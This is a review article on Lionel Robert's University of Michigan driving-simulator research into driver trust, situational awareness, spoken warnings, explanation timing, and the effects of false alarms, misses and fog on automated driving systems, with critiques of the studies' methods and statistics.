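# Lionel Robert's research on driver trust, situational awareness and automated driving systems

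## Trust, situational awareness and the experiments' common setup

Lionel Robert is a professor of information at the University of Michigan who studies how people work with and through technology. Since about 2017, part of that work has been on automated driving systems, which steer, keep speed and brake without the driver some of the time. With the engineers Dawn Tilbury and X. Jessie Yang and their students, Robert has run driving-simulator experiments on when drivers trust these systems and how that trust affects what they do.

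A driver who does not trust such a system gains little from it. According to *Situational Awareness, Driver's Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance* (Petersen, Robert and colleagues, 2019), this driver either never hands over the driving, or hands it over but keeps checking the road and so does other tasks badly. Too much trust is more dangerous, because a driver absorbed in a phone can miss the moment when the car needs help. *Trust in automated vehicles* (2023), an overview by mostly European researchers, cites fatal crashes that the American road-safety regulator and the Dutch Safety Board have linked to overtrust. Better engineering does not solve this problem. Bainbridge observed in 1983 that the human operator's contribution matters more as control systems become more advanced, and that operators of these systems lose vigilance and skill.

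### The researchers and their sponsors

Robert worked on information systems and teams before studying driving. The Automotive Research Center's profile *Lionel Robert* lists a doctorate in information systems from Indiana University and ten years as an Army transportation officer, on active and reserve duty. The driving research uses an idea from a 2009 paper on human teams by Robert, Dennis and Hung: people trust a partner when they believe the partner is capable of the task. Tilbury is a mechanical engineer, and Yang works in industrial and operations engineering. Robert directs MAVRIC, the Michigan Autonomous Vehicle Research Intergroup Collaboration, which brings together people from these departments, the robotics department and the university's Transportation Research Institute. Its sponsors have included the Army's tank and automotive research center, the Toyota Research Institute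 and Mcity, a Michigan center for research on connected and automated vehicles.

The research questions reflect the sponsors' interests. According to the Automotive Research Center's *ARC Team Explores Drivers' Trust in Automated Cars* (2020), the Army puts two soldiers in a vehicle, one to drive and one to watch the surroundings or do other work, and would like to need only one. This explains why the Army-funded experiments score drivers on a task unrelated to driving. Tilbury, who led the project, said there that the aim was "not blind trust, but appropriate trust". Mcity funded a 2017 project, *Explanations and Expectations*, to learn what a car should explain to its driver, when and how, and to give manufacturers recommendations on how the car should respond in order to promote trust. Promoting trust is a different aim from making it appropriate, and the group's research pursues both.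 A third concern is the takeover, when the driver returns to manual control. Yang, Zhou, Tilbury, Robert and Molnar had a 2020 project at Mcity to develop standard ways of measuring how well drivers manage it.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

The group's definition of trust combines two older ones. For Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), writing about organizations, to trust someone is to be willing to make oneself vulnerable to what that person does, whether or not one can monitor or control them. Lee and See (2004), writing about automation, treated trust as an attitude: a person who is vulnerable and unsure of the outcome expects the agent to help them reach their goals. Petersen and colleagues define trust as a driver's willingness to be vulnerable to the car's actions, based on the attitude that the car will help the driver achieve their goals. Under this definition, a driver must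 have something to lose in order to trust the car, so an experiment on trust has to include some penalty for failure.

Reliance is what the driver does, such as leaving the car in control or looking away from the road. In *The Influence of Risk on Driver Trust in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Petersen, Zhao and colleagues (2018) follow Lee and See in treating trust as the attitude and reliance as the behavior. However, they define trust as a willingness to rely on the system for unsupervised driving, which nearly merges the two. The distinction matters because workload and time pressure also affect reliance. A busy driver may leave the car in control because they have no free hand, and a driver who trusts the car may still watch the road out of habit.

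Trust calibration is the match between a driver's trust and what the car can do. Trust beyond the car's abilities (overtrust) tends to lead to misuse, and trust that falls short of them (undertrust) to disuse. *Trust in automated vehicles* criticizes some researchers for still aiming for as much trust as possible, whatever the technology. It also treats calibration as more than matching one level of trust to one level of reliability. A driver may judge the car correctly on an open highway and wrongly at roadworks, so experience should be measured by the kinds of situation a driver has met rather than by miles. The paper cites an on-road study by Beggiato and colleagues in which fifteen drivers new to adaptive cruise control used it on ten drives over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive and leveled off after the fifth. In the two Army-funded studies, drivers spent about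 ten minutes in each condition and met essentially one kind of difficulty. Those sessions can show how a warning changes a newcomer's trust, but they are too short and too uniform to show where trust would settle.

### Situational awareness

Mica Endsley's 1995 account divides situational awareness into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and projecting what will happen next. A driver might see a stopped car, understand that it is in their lane, and foresee that they will reach it in a few seconds unless their car changes course. Petersen and colleagues argue that such awareness should raise trust. Driving is unpredictable, and a driver who cannot tell whether the car can handle the situation will be tempted to leave their other task and look at the road. If the car provides that information, the driver should have less need to look.

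Researchers mostly measure situational awareness in one of two ways. They can freeze the simulation and question the driver about the scene, which tests the three levels directly but interrupts the drive at the worst moments. Or they can ask for ratings afterward, which is what the 2019 study did, with a scale that Taylor published in 1990. Drivers rate the demand on their attention (D), the supply of attention they had to give (S) and their understanding of the situation (U), each from 1 to 7, and the score is

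U + (S − D).

The score can range from −5 to 13. Only one of its three terms is about understanding, and none measures whether the driver understood the road situation correctly. A driver who feels relaxed and well informed will score high even if they have missed something.

### Levels of automation

The Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. The important change in the driver's duties comes between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 1 car might keep its distance from the car ahead or stay centered in its lane, and a Level 2 car can do both at once, but at both levels the human is formally still driving and must supervise constantly. At Level 3 the driver may stop watching the road but must take over when the car requests it. At Level 4 the car can drive without relying on a human to take over, but only in certain places and conditions. At Level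 5 it can drive wherever and whenever a trained driver could. *Trust in automated vehicles* argues that overtrust is the serious safety problem at the lower levels, while at the higher levels the more likely and less serious problem is that people don't use a system that works.

The car in the Michigan simulator does not fit neatly into one level of this scale. It held its lane and speed, roughly as a Level 2 car does, but the experiment paid drivers to look away, which the standard allows only from Level 3 up. The car's "take control now" message resembled a Level 3 request. With the messages switched off, drivers had a Level 2 car but a financial reason to treat it as a higher-level one. The standard also reserves the phrase "automated driving" for Level 3 and above, so the group uses "automated driving system" more loosely than the standard does.

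### How the researchers measured trust

Questionnaires remain the most common way to measure trust in human–robot research because they are cheap and easy to repeat, as *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) notes. The Michigan group adapted one that Muir and Moray published in 1996 for operators of a simulated industrial process. In the 2018 version, drivers rated the car from 1 ("no trust at all") to 7 ("complete trust") on competence, predictability, reliability over time, dependability and responsibility, and the researchers averaged the ratings. A scale designed for industrial operators may not suit drivers. In *Old Wine in New Bottles*, Esterwood, Bhatti and Robert (2024) consider the broader question of whether each type of agent needs its own measure of trustworthiness, and see no compelling reason to think so without evidence.

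More awkwardly, the five questions are about the car. Drivers report how well it performed its function and how far they could count on it, so their answers measure how trustworthy they found it and only indirectly their own willingness to be vulnerable. The choice of questions can matter a good deal. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) used two established questionnaires after people had worked with a robot, one mainly about the robot's performance (what percentage of the time was it reliable?) and the other about how the encounter felt (did its movements make the person uneasy?). The two overlap, but a robot could do well on the first and badly on the second. Questionnaires given after a session may also miss moment-to-moment changes in trust.

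The group also recorded drivers' behavior. A head-mounted eye-tracker measured the monitoring ratio, the share of time a driver spends looking at the road scene, and the monitoring frequency, the rate at which the driver's gaze switches between the road and elsewhere. Drivers who trust the car less should watch the road more. Research outside Michigan supports this, as Hergeth and colleagues found a strong relationship in 2016 between drivers' reported trust and how often they checked the road. In the 2019 study, the group also timed takeovers, reasoning that a trusting driver would wait for the car's message and so take over later and closer to the obstacle. The final measure was heart rate. Stress raises the pulse, and a perceived threat tends to lower heart rate variability, the variation in the intervals between beats, so a trusting driver should have a slower and more variable heartbeat.

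These measures disagreed in the 2019 study: drivers reported about the same trust under two kinds of spoken warning but took over later under one of them. Petersen and colleagues point out that psychologists have long known that attitudes and behavior can differ, and concede that for some drivers the timing of a takeover may have had little to do with trust. That seems right, since a late takeover can be a sign of confidence but can equally come from a driver too absorbed in the search task to notice anything. Heart rate is a poor measure of trust for a similar reason, since a demanding task may keep it steady whatever the driver thinks of the car. Gaze is probably the best behavioral measure because it is itself a form of reliance, though it also depends on the reward for the other task.

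### The simulator, the search task and the score

The 2018 and 2019 studies used nearly the same apparatus. Drivers sat in a stationary simulator facing three screens. The simulated car kept its lane and speed on a two-lane highway and could brake in an emergency, but the researchers told drivers that it could not steer around a stopped vehicle at highway speed. When there was a stopped vehicle in the lane, the driver had to steer or brake, or the car would make an emergency stop.

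In the 2019 study, the posted limit was 70 mph and there was no other moving traffic. Drivers met four stopped vehicles in each session of about ten minutes, two or three of them in their own lane. The 2018 study had ten encounters per session and added fog and false alarms. It doesn't give a speed, but it puts a stopped car in clear weather about 1,000 feet and 14 seconds away, which implies about 50 mph.

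A secondary task is any task other than driving that the driver does while the car drives. In these experiments it was a visual search on a touchscreen mounted where a car's center console would be. The search was a modified standard laboratory task, meant to resemble using a phone or an infotainment system. Drivers looked for a single letter Q in a field of Os. In the 2018 description, they tapped the screen when they found the Q, and all the letters turned into circles. They then had to tap the circle where the Q had been, so a driver who had not found it would have to guess.

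Each correct search earned one point. A collision or an emergency stop cost 25. The highest scorers won cash. In the 2019 study a typical driver completed about 145 searches per session, or one every 4.1 seconds, so the penalty was worth

25 × 4.1 ≈ 100 seconds of work.

If a driver spends a tenth of the session looking at the road and can't search during that time, they lose 60 seconds of searching, or about 15 points. That is worthwhile if it prevents even one emergency stop, and a driver who missed three stopped cars would lose 75 points, over half of a typical session's total. But if the car gives dependable warnings, the driver loses the 15 points for no benefit. The scoring gives drivers a reason to rely on the car to the degree that they trust it, as a test of trust requires.

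In the 2019 study, drivers also lost 15 points, about a minute's work, if they came within 250 feet of a stopped vehicle before changing lanes, a distance covered in 2.4 seconds at 70 mph. The researchers treated a close approach as a sign of trust, so beyond that point they were penalizing the behavior they wanted to measure. Prizes for the top scorers may also have encouraged risk-taking, because a driver with no chance of a prize had nothing more to lose by crashing. The stakes were only points and a little money, and Petersen and colleagues acknowledge that people may behave differently in a real car.

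### A task to support or a distraction to prevent

Much earlier research on trust in automated cars assumed that drivers are, or should be, always watching the road in case they have to take over. It treated phones and touchscreens as distractions that researchers should prevent or compensate for. Petersen and colleagues accept this where the goal is to keep attention on driving, but they think it ignores much of what automation is for, and that if the car can drive, the driver's other work deserves support. As Robert told Newman in *Building trust between driverless car and driver*, "we wanted drivers to be distracted and focus on a different task," though the driver was still supposed to keep enough situational awareness to take back control.

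The premise is reasonable for a soldier with surveillance to do, or for a car that can drive unsupervised. It is harder to defend for a car that needs the driver to intervene two or three times in ten minutes. *Trust in automated vehicles* adds the objection that secondary tasks may make it harder for drivers to calibrate their trust, because a driver who is busy with something else does not see how the car behaves. The Michigan group's spoken warnings partly address this, since a driver can hear them without looking up. But that driver then knows the car mainly through its warnings and has little else to check them against.

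## How warnings and explanations affect trust and the secondary task

The 2019 study by Petersen and colleagues tested whether drivers trust a car more, and are freer to do other work, when it keeps them informed about the road. The researchers compared three levels of support for situational awareness. With no support, the car was silent. With low support, a voice announced "Stopped vehicle ahead" before every stopped vehicle. With high support, the voice then also said "Take control now" if the vehicle was in the driver's lane or "No action needed" if it was in the other lane.

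Thirty drivers from a Midwestern public university completed all three drives, and the researchers rotated the order so that practice would not favor one condition. The drivers were 26 years old on average, and 22 of them were men. 80% had never used adaptive cruise control, and 87% had never used lane-keeping assistance.

A stopped vehicle came into view about 14 seconds before the car would reach it. In the announcement drives, the voice spoke when 5 seconds remained. In the instruction drives, the announcement came at 6.5 seconds and the instruction at 5. Drivers who heard instructions got both better advice and 1.5 seconds' more notice, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

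### Trust, gaze and heart rate

| Measure (average) | Silent | Announcement | Announcement and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust score | 27.8 | 30.6 | 31.3 |
| Monitoring ratio | .180 | .120 | .125 |
| Takeover, seconds after the stopped vehicle appeared | 9.1 | 8.0 | 9.9 |
| Distance from the stopped vehicle before changing lanes, meters | 97 | 130 | 85 |

All four measures differed significantly across the three conditions. Both kinds of message raised trust above its level in the silent drives, but the instruction did not detectably raise it beyond the announcement. The trust score is evidently a total of several seven-point ratings. If the questionnaire had the same five questions as the 2018 version, the average rating rose from 5.6 to 6.3 out of 7, so drivers already trusted the silent car a good deal.

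Petersen and colleagues offer two explanations for the similar trust scores. Drivers may have needed only to know that a vehicle was ahead, or they may have felt that the announcement and their own judgment were enough. They suggest testing whether instructions are more useful when the task is harder. The answer would matter to designers, because working out what the driver should do may take more computing power than reporting an obstacle.

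Drivers also spent less time watching the road when they received messages, about 12% of the drive compared with 18% in silent drives. Over ten minutes, that frees about 35 seconds, enough for eight or nine more searches at the typical pace. How often they monitored the road did not change significantly.

Heart rate averaged 110, 110 and 120 beats per minute in the three conditions, and heart rate variability averaged 650, 590 and 620 milliseconds. Neither difference was significant, but the readings look doubtful. At 110 beats per minute, the beats are about 545 milliseconds apart. The variability measure is a kind of average difference between one interval and the next, so a figure of 650 would mean the intervals typically changed by more than their own length. Healthy young people sitting in a simulator do not have pulses that irregular, so the null result is poor evidence about stress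 or trust.

### What a late takeover means

Drivers waited 1.9 seconds longer to take over, and came 45 meters closer to the stopped vehicle, with instructions than with announcements alone. The researchers assumed that a late takeover is a sign of trust, and on that assumption drivers showed more trust with instructions. Neither timing nor distance differed significantly between the instruction drives and the silent ones.

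The timing of the messages suggests a simpler explanation, that drivers may have just done what the voice told them. "Take control now" came about 9 seconds after the stopped vehicle appeared, and drivers took over at 9.9 seconds on average. A driver who waits for a warning is still relying on it to come, but can trust the warnings completely while knowing that the car cannot steer around the obstacle.

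In the announcement drives, drivers took over earlier than in the silent drives even though they spent less time watching the road, a result Petersen and colleagues call unexpected. The announcement also came about 9 seconds after the vehicle appeared, but the average takeover came at 8.0 seconds, so drivers must often have acted before hearing it. They may have decided not to wait for the announcement because they had learned that it came late and did not say which lane the vehicle was in, but the study did not test this.

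Drivers took over at about the same time with instructions as without them, but watched the road less when they had instructions. The researchers see this as the practical benefit of the instructions, which is a reasonable interpretation. However, waiting longer also left drivers little margin. The average lane change in the instruction drives came at 85 meters, only 9 meters short of the distance at which drivers lost 15 points. At 70 mph, a car covers those 9 meters in about 0.3 seconds.

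### Whether awareness produced the trust

The study's premise is that greater situational awareness leads to greater trust. Drivers rated how well they understood the situation on a seven-point scale, averaging 4.3 in the silent drives, 4.3 with announcements and 4.7 with instructions. Only the instructions improved understanding, yet announcements alone produced most of the gain in trust. Drivers may have trusted the car more because they had learned that it would alert them, even if they didn't understand the road any better.

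The overall awareness scores are inconclusive because they contain an error. The published averages of 7.9, 8.2 and 8.9 match understanding plus attention supply, but the formula then subtracts attention demand. The article also lists attention supply in the instruction drives as 2.2, although the total of 8.9 implies 4.2 and the text describes supply as higher than in the silent drives. The preprint has the same figures.

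Replacing 2.2 with 4.2 and subtracting demand gives averages of 5.1, 5.9 and 6.7. The order stays the same, but the announcement's advantage over silence grows from 0.3 to 0.8. Petersen and colleagues concluded that only instructions raised overall awareness significantly, but a corrected analysis might not support that conclusion.

### Trust and the search task

To test whether trust was associated with better performance on the secondary task, the researchers fitted three regression models to the number of correct searches in each drive. The first used only the drivers' age, driving experience, handedness and general inclination to trust automation, none of which predicted the score. The second added trust in the car (coefficient 2.80, p = .17) and the message condition (coefficient 0.32, p = .81), but neither was significant.

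The third model allowed for moderation, meaning that the relationship between trust and searches could depend on the condition. Leaving out the drivers' background traits, it was

searches = 143.16 + 5.71T − 0.29C + 3.83(T × C),

where T is trust and C is the condition. The coefficients for trust and for the interaction were now both significant. The article gives p < .001 for the interaction, but its own test statistic (t = 3.02 with about 28 degrees of freedom) corresponds to about .005, which is still strong evidence.

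In this model, each extra unit of trust goes with 5.71 + 3.83C more searches. The size of the effect depends on how the researchers turned the three conditions into numbers, which the article does not state. Suppose they used −1 for silence, 0 for announcements and 1 for instructions, and measured trust in standard deviations from its average. One standard deviation more trust would then go with

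- 1.9 more searches in the silent drives,
- 5.7 more with announcements,
- 9.5 more with instructions.

If the researchers used 0, 1 and 2 instead, the figures would be 5.7, 9.5 and 13.4. The first coding fits their description better, since they report that trust made little difference in the silent drives and a large difference with instructions. They also report that trust made little difference with announcements alone, which is hard to reconcile with the model because any evenly spaced coding puts the announcement figure halfway between the other two.

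The first coding also helps explain why trust had no significant effect in the second model, which fits one slope to all the drives. Trust ratings varied most in the silent drives, where trust made the least difference, so those drives would lower the single slope.

Petersen and colleagues conclude that "trust is not enough" to improve performance and that the car must also tell the driver what to do. This makes sense, because a driver who trusts a silent car still has to look up for stopped vehicles, while one who trusts a car that gives instructions can keep searching until it gives one. But the researchers randomized only the order of the messages, not how much drivers trusted the car, so the link between trust and searches is a correlation. Drivers rated their trust after each drive, and those who had just scored well without any close calls may have rated it higher for that reason.

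The models do not show that the messages raised secondary task scores on average, although the article's summary describes better performance as a result of the added awareness. The second model, which held trust constant, showed almost no difference between conditions, and the article does not give the average number of searches in each. Drivers looked away from the road for longer when they had messages, but it is unclear how much more work they got done.

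Every message in the experiment was correct, so drivers who looked away because they trusted the warnings were right to do so, and no one could be harmed by trusting them too much. The researchers list as limits the use of a simulator and a sample of drivers who were young, mostly male and inexperienced with such systems. They also say a longer study would be needed to see how trust changes with use.

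### When a car should explain itself

The stopped-vehicle messages all came before the driver had to act. A car can also explain its own maneuvers, before or after making them. Earlier studies of these explanations had mixed results, and Du, Haspiel and colleagues, including Robert, Tilbury and Yang, suspected in *Look Who's Talking Now* (2019) that timing was the reason. They drew on uncertainty reduction theory, which holds that people seek information about others to predict their behavior. On this theory, any explanation should raise trust, an advance explanation should raise it more, and a chance to veto the maneuver should raise it most.

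Thirty-two people sat in a Nissan Versa facing projected road scenes. The simulated car was a Level 4 vehicle that never needed them to drive, and the researchers told them they could not take control once it was driving itself. They had no secondary task, so the study covers trust but not how well people work while the car drives.

Each person took four drives of six to eight minutes, with three unexpected events in each. In one drive, the car gave no explanations. In another, it explained its action 7 seconds before taking it ("Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down."). In a third, it gave the explanation within a second after acting. In the remaining drive, the car described a proposed action and, 7 seconds later, asked for permission to take it.

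Participants gave higher trust ratings with advance explanations than in any of the other three conditions. When Du and colleagues averaged the trust ratings for advance and late explanations, the result did not differ significantly from the rating with no explanation (p = .48). Participants also liked the car better with advance explanations than with none. Anxiety and mental workload did not change significantly.

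Asking for permission did not raise trust ratings. Participants rated the car that asked as less intelligent than the one that explained itself and went ahead. Du and colleagues suggest that participants took the questions as a sign that the car could not decide alone. Yet when participants ranked the four conditions by trust at the end, they put the permission drive about level with advance explanations and above the other two. The researchers note that the questionnaire defined trust by qualities such as competence and predictability, while the ranking let people use their own definition. The ranking form also described each condition in words, such as "Information provided before events", so people could have ranked the idea of being consulted favorably even if they had not enjoyed it during the drive.

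A flaw in the design makes the effect of timing less certain. Each drive had one event involving another vehicle, one involving police and one change of route, and the researchers varied the order of these types. But each condition had its own particular events. With advance explanations, the car slowed behind an oversized vehicle, avoided a traffic jam and pulled over for a police car. With late explanations, it changed lanes for a parked police car and again for a truck that had stopped abruptly, and it rerouted around a hazard. Sudden lane changes might lower trust regardless of when the explanation comes. In the permission drive, the car asked, "Unclear lane lines, reroute?", which revealed a weakness in its vision that the other drives did not. Du and colleagues do not include this flaw among the five limits they list for their study. Rotating the same events through all four conditions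 would have avoided the problem.

Independent research gives the timing hypothesis some support. Du and colleagues reviewed four earlier experiments. The three in which the car spoke before acting found benefits, though only one of them measured trust directly. The fourth, by Körber and colleagues, gave explanations after a takeover request and found that people understood the system better but did not trust it significantly more. Robert was more definite in *It's easier to trust automated vehicles when we know what they plan* (University of Michigan School of Information, 2019), saying that explanations promote trust only if they come before the car acts. That is the most likely reading of the evidence, but his own group's experiment cannot establish it because the events differed between conditions.

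### What the car says, and in what voice

The content of an explanation matters as well as its timing. In 2015, Koo and colleagues compared messages that gave the reason for a car's action ("obstacle ahead") with messages that described the action ("the car is braking"). Drivers felt most positive about the car when they heard only the reason, but they drove most safely when they heard both and least safely when they heard only the action.

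Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou (2022), in *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving*, matched explanations to Endsley's three levels of situational awareness. They worked at the University of Michigan's Dearborn campus, without Robert. Their 340 online participants watched six short videos of a car doing something unexpected. One group saw only what the car had detected ("Running pedestrian detected"), a second also saw what it meant ("Pedestrian has an intention to cross the street"), and a third saw both plus a prediction ("90% risk of hitting a pedestrian"). A control group saw no explanation.

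Trust was highest in the group that received the meaning without the prediction, though the differences were small. This group also reported a higher workload than the control group. The trust result qualifies the 2019 claim that a car should project what comes next, and it agrees with the 2019 finding that adding instructions to announcements did not detectably increase trust. The wording of the prediction may be partly responsible, since a 90% risk of hitting someone is unlikely to reassure drivers.

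Avetisyan and colleagues also tested awareness more directly than the 2019 study did, by stopping each video and asking viewers what was happening. All three kinds of explanation improved the answers, with no significant difference between them, but trust varied with the kind of explanation. Trust and awareness did not rise together in either study. The videos are a weaker test of driving because viewers had no other task and faced no risk.

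Robert's group has since studied other features of explanations. In *The Impact of Modality, Technology Suspicion, and NDRT Engagement*, Zhang, Esterwood and colleagues (2023) examined whether the effectiveness of explanations depends on how the car delivers them, how suspicious people are of technology and whether they are busy with a secondary task. Participants in the work of Du and colleagues were free to watch the road, so those results may not apply to people busy with another task. Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025) start from the questions users want answered, whereas the 2019 experiments used messages the researchers had chosen.

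Zhang, Yang and Robert distinguish cognitive trust, the belief that the car is capable and reliable, from affective trust, an emotional bond with it. In *From the Head or the Heart?* (2021), they designed an experiment to separate the effects of explanations on each kind of trust. Their 2025 paper, *Understanding Explanation Content for Cognitive and Affective Trust in Automated Vehicles*, concerns the types of explanation that build trust.

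They also found that the car's voice affects trust. According to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Sound familiar?* (2025), more than 300 American drivers watched six videos in which a car explained its driving aloud. Those who heard a voice of their own gender reported more of both kinds of trust, while a voice close to their own age mainly strengthened the emotional bond. When the voice matched a driver's gender but not traditional gender roles, the gain was mainly emotional. The researchers warn that designing voices around such roles could reinforce stereotypes, and suggest customizable or gender-neutral voices instead.

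This finding also qualifies the 2019 results, because a familiar-sounding voice can make a driver believe the car is more competent without giving any information about how well it drives. A warning about a stopped vehicle, by contrast, gives the driver a reason to look away until the warning comes.

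## How unreliable warnings and poor visibility affect trust

The messages drivers heard in the 2019 study were always correct, but real warning systems make mistakes, and fog makes it harder for drivers to check what the car reports. The Michigan group treated both problems as forms of risk, which the 2018 paper by Petersen and colleagues defines as the degree of uncertainty in a situation. The paper draws on research about human teams, in which people took a chance on a partner only when their trust exceeded the risk they perceived.

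### Two kinds of risk

Internal risk, such as wrong warnings, comes from the automated driving system itself, and external risk, such as fog, comes from the driving environment. Petersen and colleagues separated them because earlier research suggested that they have opposite effects on trust. Wrong warnings give drivers a reason to trust the car less. Fog makes drivers more vulnerable, and some studies had found that feeling vulnerable prompts people to trust. By this reasoning, drivers who cannot see far should trust and rely on the car more. The researchers also asked whether each kind of risk moderates the relationship between trust and reliance.

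The prediction about fog was the weaker one from the start. A driver in fog may need the car's help more, and so rely on it more, without trusting it more.

### The experiment

Thirty-six drivers from the Ann Arbor area, about 23 years old on average, each took four drives of about ten minutes while doing the usual search task. There was one drive for each combination of two levels of reliability and two levels of visibility, and the researchers varied the order. The car gave the same spoken announcements and instructions as in the fullest version of the 2019 study.

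In the reliable drives, all ten warnings were correct. In the unreliable drives, three of the ten were false alarms, at the second, third and fifth encounters. The researchers put them early because previous studies had found that early failures affect trust more than later ones. The warnings in these drives were therefore 70% reliable overall, but 40% reliable over the first five encounters and 100% over the last five. Drivers completed the trust questionnaire after all ten.

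Drivers could see about 1,000 feet down the road in clear weather and about 500 in fog. The paper gives these distances as 14 and 7 seconds of travel, but at 70 mph, the speed limit in the 2019 study, they would be 9.7 and 4.9 seconds. In fog, the warning played just before the stopped vehicle came into view, so drivers briefly had no way to check it. In clear weather, they could check it as soon as they looked up.

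Neither kind of risk put drivers in much danger. The unreliable car gave false warnings but also gave every real one, so a driver who obeyed every warning was as safe as in the reliable car and lost only the time spent looking up unnecessarily. The fog did not delay the warnings much, so poor visibility made little difference to a driver who waited for the voice before looking up.

### What happened to trust

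In the 2018 paper, drivers trusted the car less when its warnings were unreliable, and fog made little difference. This result is preliminary because it compares averages without a statistical test and uses only the 27 questionnaires completed online, leaving out 11 completed on paper. Together, these make 38 questionnaires, two more than the stated number of participants.

*How internal and external risks affect the relationships between trust and driver behavior* (Azevedo-Sa, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) reports the full analysis, which covers 37 drivers. It has the same two-by-two design and apparently draws on the same experiment, so the two papers should not count as independent evidence. Low reliability reduced trust, but low visibility had no significant effect. Trust also rose over time when the car was reliable.

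The questionnaire may partly explain the result for fog. If the 2021 analysis used the same questions as the 2018 paper, drivers rated the car itself, and they had no reason to change those ratings in fog when the warnings were as good as before. They might have answered differently if asked how willing they were to look away. With 37 drivers, the study could also have missed a small effect. Still, the result is consistent with other research. *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) cites a study in which internal errors, such as a faulty sensor, lowered trust significantly compared with external problems such as roadblocks.

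Simulated fog may also worry people less than real fog. Drivers on real roads seem reluctant to let go of the controls even when the car assists them. In *On road trust and perceived risk in level 2 automation*, 30 people drove a Toyota Corolla with driving support. They overrode its lane centering about three times a minute and kept their feet on or above the pedals while using adaptive cruise control.

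### What happened to the search task and to gaze

Drivers who trusted the car more did better on the search task, especially when the warnings were reliable. The 2019 study found something similar, with the link strongest when the car gave instructions. In both studies, drivers with more trust did more work when the car gave them good reason to look away from the road. A driver who trusts a car that raises false alarms keeps interrupting the search to look for vehicles that aren't there. As in 2019, the link between trust and search scores is only a correlation.

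Visibility had no such effect on the search task, but it did affect gaze. Drivers with more trust in the car generally watched the road less. Azevedo-Sa and colleagues found that this relationship was weaker in fog, but that reliability did not affect it.

The fog result has two plausible explanations, with different implications for safety. Fog may have made wary drivers less watchful, because there was little to see and the warning would come before the obstacle appeared anyway. Or it may have made trusting drivers more watchful, because fog feels dangerous even to someone who trusts the car. Either change would narrow the difference between the two groups. Whichever is right, in fog a driver's glances at the road are a weaker sign of trust than in clear weather, which is a problem for a car that tries to infer trust from where the driver looks.

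### False alarms and misses

A warning system can report something that is not there (a false alarm) or fail to report something that is (a miss). The distinction comes from signal detection theory, which treats detection as a decision made on uncertain evidence. A car's designers choose how strong the sensors' evidence of an obstacle must be before the car gives a warning. Lowering this threshold lets the car catch more real obstacles but also raises more false alarms, and raising it has the opposite effect. Designers therefore cannot reduce both errors at once with the same sensors, and *Is Too Much System Caution Counterproductive?* (2020) describes this as a choice that engineers of automatic emergency braking have to make.

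False alarms and misses also affect drivers' behavior differently. Drivers who have experienced false alarms tend to respond late to warnings or ignore them, which researchers call reduced compliance. Those who have experienced misses watch the system more closely and take over without a prompt, which is called reduced reliance. In the 2018 and 2021 papers, "unreliable" meant false alarms only, so those results don't show how drivers respond when a car fails to warn them.

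In *Error Type, Risk, Performance, and Trust*, Zhao, Azevedo-Sa and colleagues (2019) proposed comparing the effects of false alarms and misses. Earlier findings conflicted. Chancey and colleagues (2017) found that false alarms affected trust more than misses did. Two other studies found that false alarms did more harm to the main task of operating the system, while misses did more harm to the secondary task, presumably because operators who expect misses have to keep checking. Zhao and colleagues predicted that misses would harm both trust and the search task more, since a miss can cause a crash while a false alarm is a nuisance. They also predicted that errors would reduce trust more on straight roads than on curvy ones, because drivers would expect the car to handle an easy road and be more forgiving on a hard one.

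Azevedo-Sa, Jayaraman and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing the Effects of False Alarms and Misses on Humans' Trust*, reported the results. The researchers divided 80 participants, aged 18 to 51, among four versions of the car. Each version met 12 events per drive:

| Version | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0 | 0 |
| False alarms | 4 | 0 |
| Misses | 0 | 4 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

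Each participant drove once on a straight road and once on a curvy one. Trust after the drive differed significantly across the four versions (F(3, 156) = 23.33, p < .001) and was higher after false alarms than after misses (t(39) = 3.82, p < .001).

The numbers in parentheses show a problem with these tests. Eighty people took two drives each, for a total of 160, and a figure of 156 means that the analysis treated all the drives as independent, although each person contributed two. The second test has the degrees of freedom of a comparison between 40 matched pairs, but false alarms and misses were given to different people. The conclusion probably still holds, because even if each person's two ratings were identical, so that the second added no information, the test statistic would fall to roughly 2.7, with a p-value of about .01.

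Misses damaged trust more than the same number of false alarms. This contradicts Chancey and colleagues, possibly because of the consequences of each error. In the Michigan experiment, if the system missed an obstacle and the driver didn't notice it either, the emergency brakes engaged and the driver lost points. After a false alarm, the driver lost only a few seconds. In a job where checking an alarm is slow and a miss has mild consequences, false alarms might well damage trust more.

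The experiment compared four false alarms with four misses, so its result does not show that designers should prefer false alarms. Obstacles that require a takeover are rare on real roads, so a sensitive detector could produce many false alarms for each miss it prevents. A designer would want to know how many false alarms do as much harm as one miss. Drivers may also learn to ignore an overcautious car's warnings even if they still think fairly well of the car.

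The effect of curvy roads on trust is less clear. Participants perceived more risk on them, and those who perceived more risk trusted the car less. The errors could explain that correlation, since a driver whose car has just missed four obstacles will probably report both high risk and low trust. The paper reports no direct test of whether curves lowered trust. According to its abstract, risky roads strengthen the effects of errors, the opposite of what Zhao and colleagues had predicted, but the results include no test of that interaction either. The researchers also recorded search scores, but the results omit them, so the paper does not show whether the predictions about performance were correct.

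### What people hear beforehand and what they see

People may also see automated cars as risky because of what they have heard about them. In *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception*, Avetisyan, Abolarin and colleagues (2025) tested whether such information still matters once people see an automated car operating. Yang co-wrote the paper without Robert or Tilbury.

The study had 70 participants in its final sample. One group first learned that self-driving vehicles have 9.1 accidents per million miles, compared with 4.1 for human drivers. A second group heard about the lives that automation could save, and a third heard nothing. Everyone then watched recordings of two real drives on a desktop screen. In one, the car could not get through a construction zone, received wrong guidance from its remote support team and did not clearly explain what had gone wrong. The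 other drive went smoothly.

Before the drives, the group that heard about accidents trusted automated vehicles least, and the group that heard about lives saved trusted them most. After the drives, what people had heard no longer made a significant difference to trust or perceived risk. The three groups' average trust ranged from 3.2 to 3.5 out of 7 for the faulty drive and from 5.1 to 5.4 for the smooth one. Watching the car for a few minutes affected trust more than what people had just heard about it, which fits the Michigan simulator results, where the car's errors affected trust but the fog did not.

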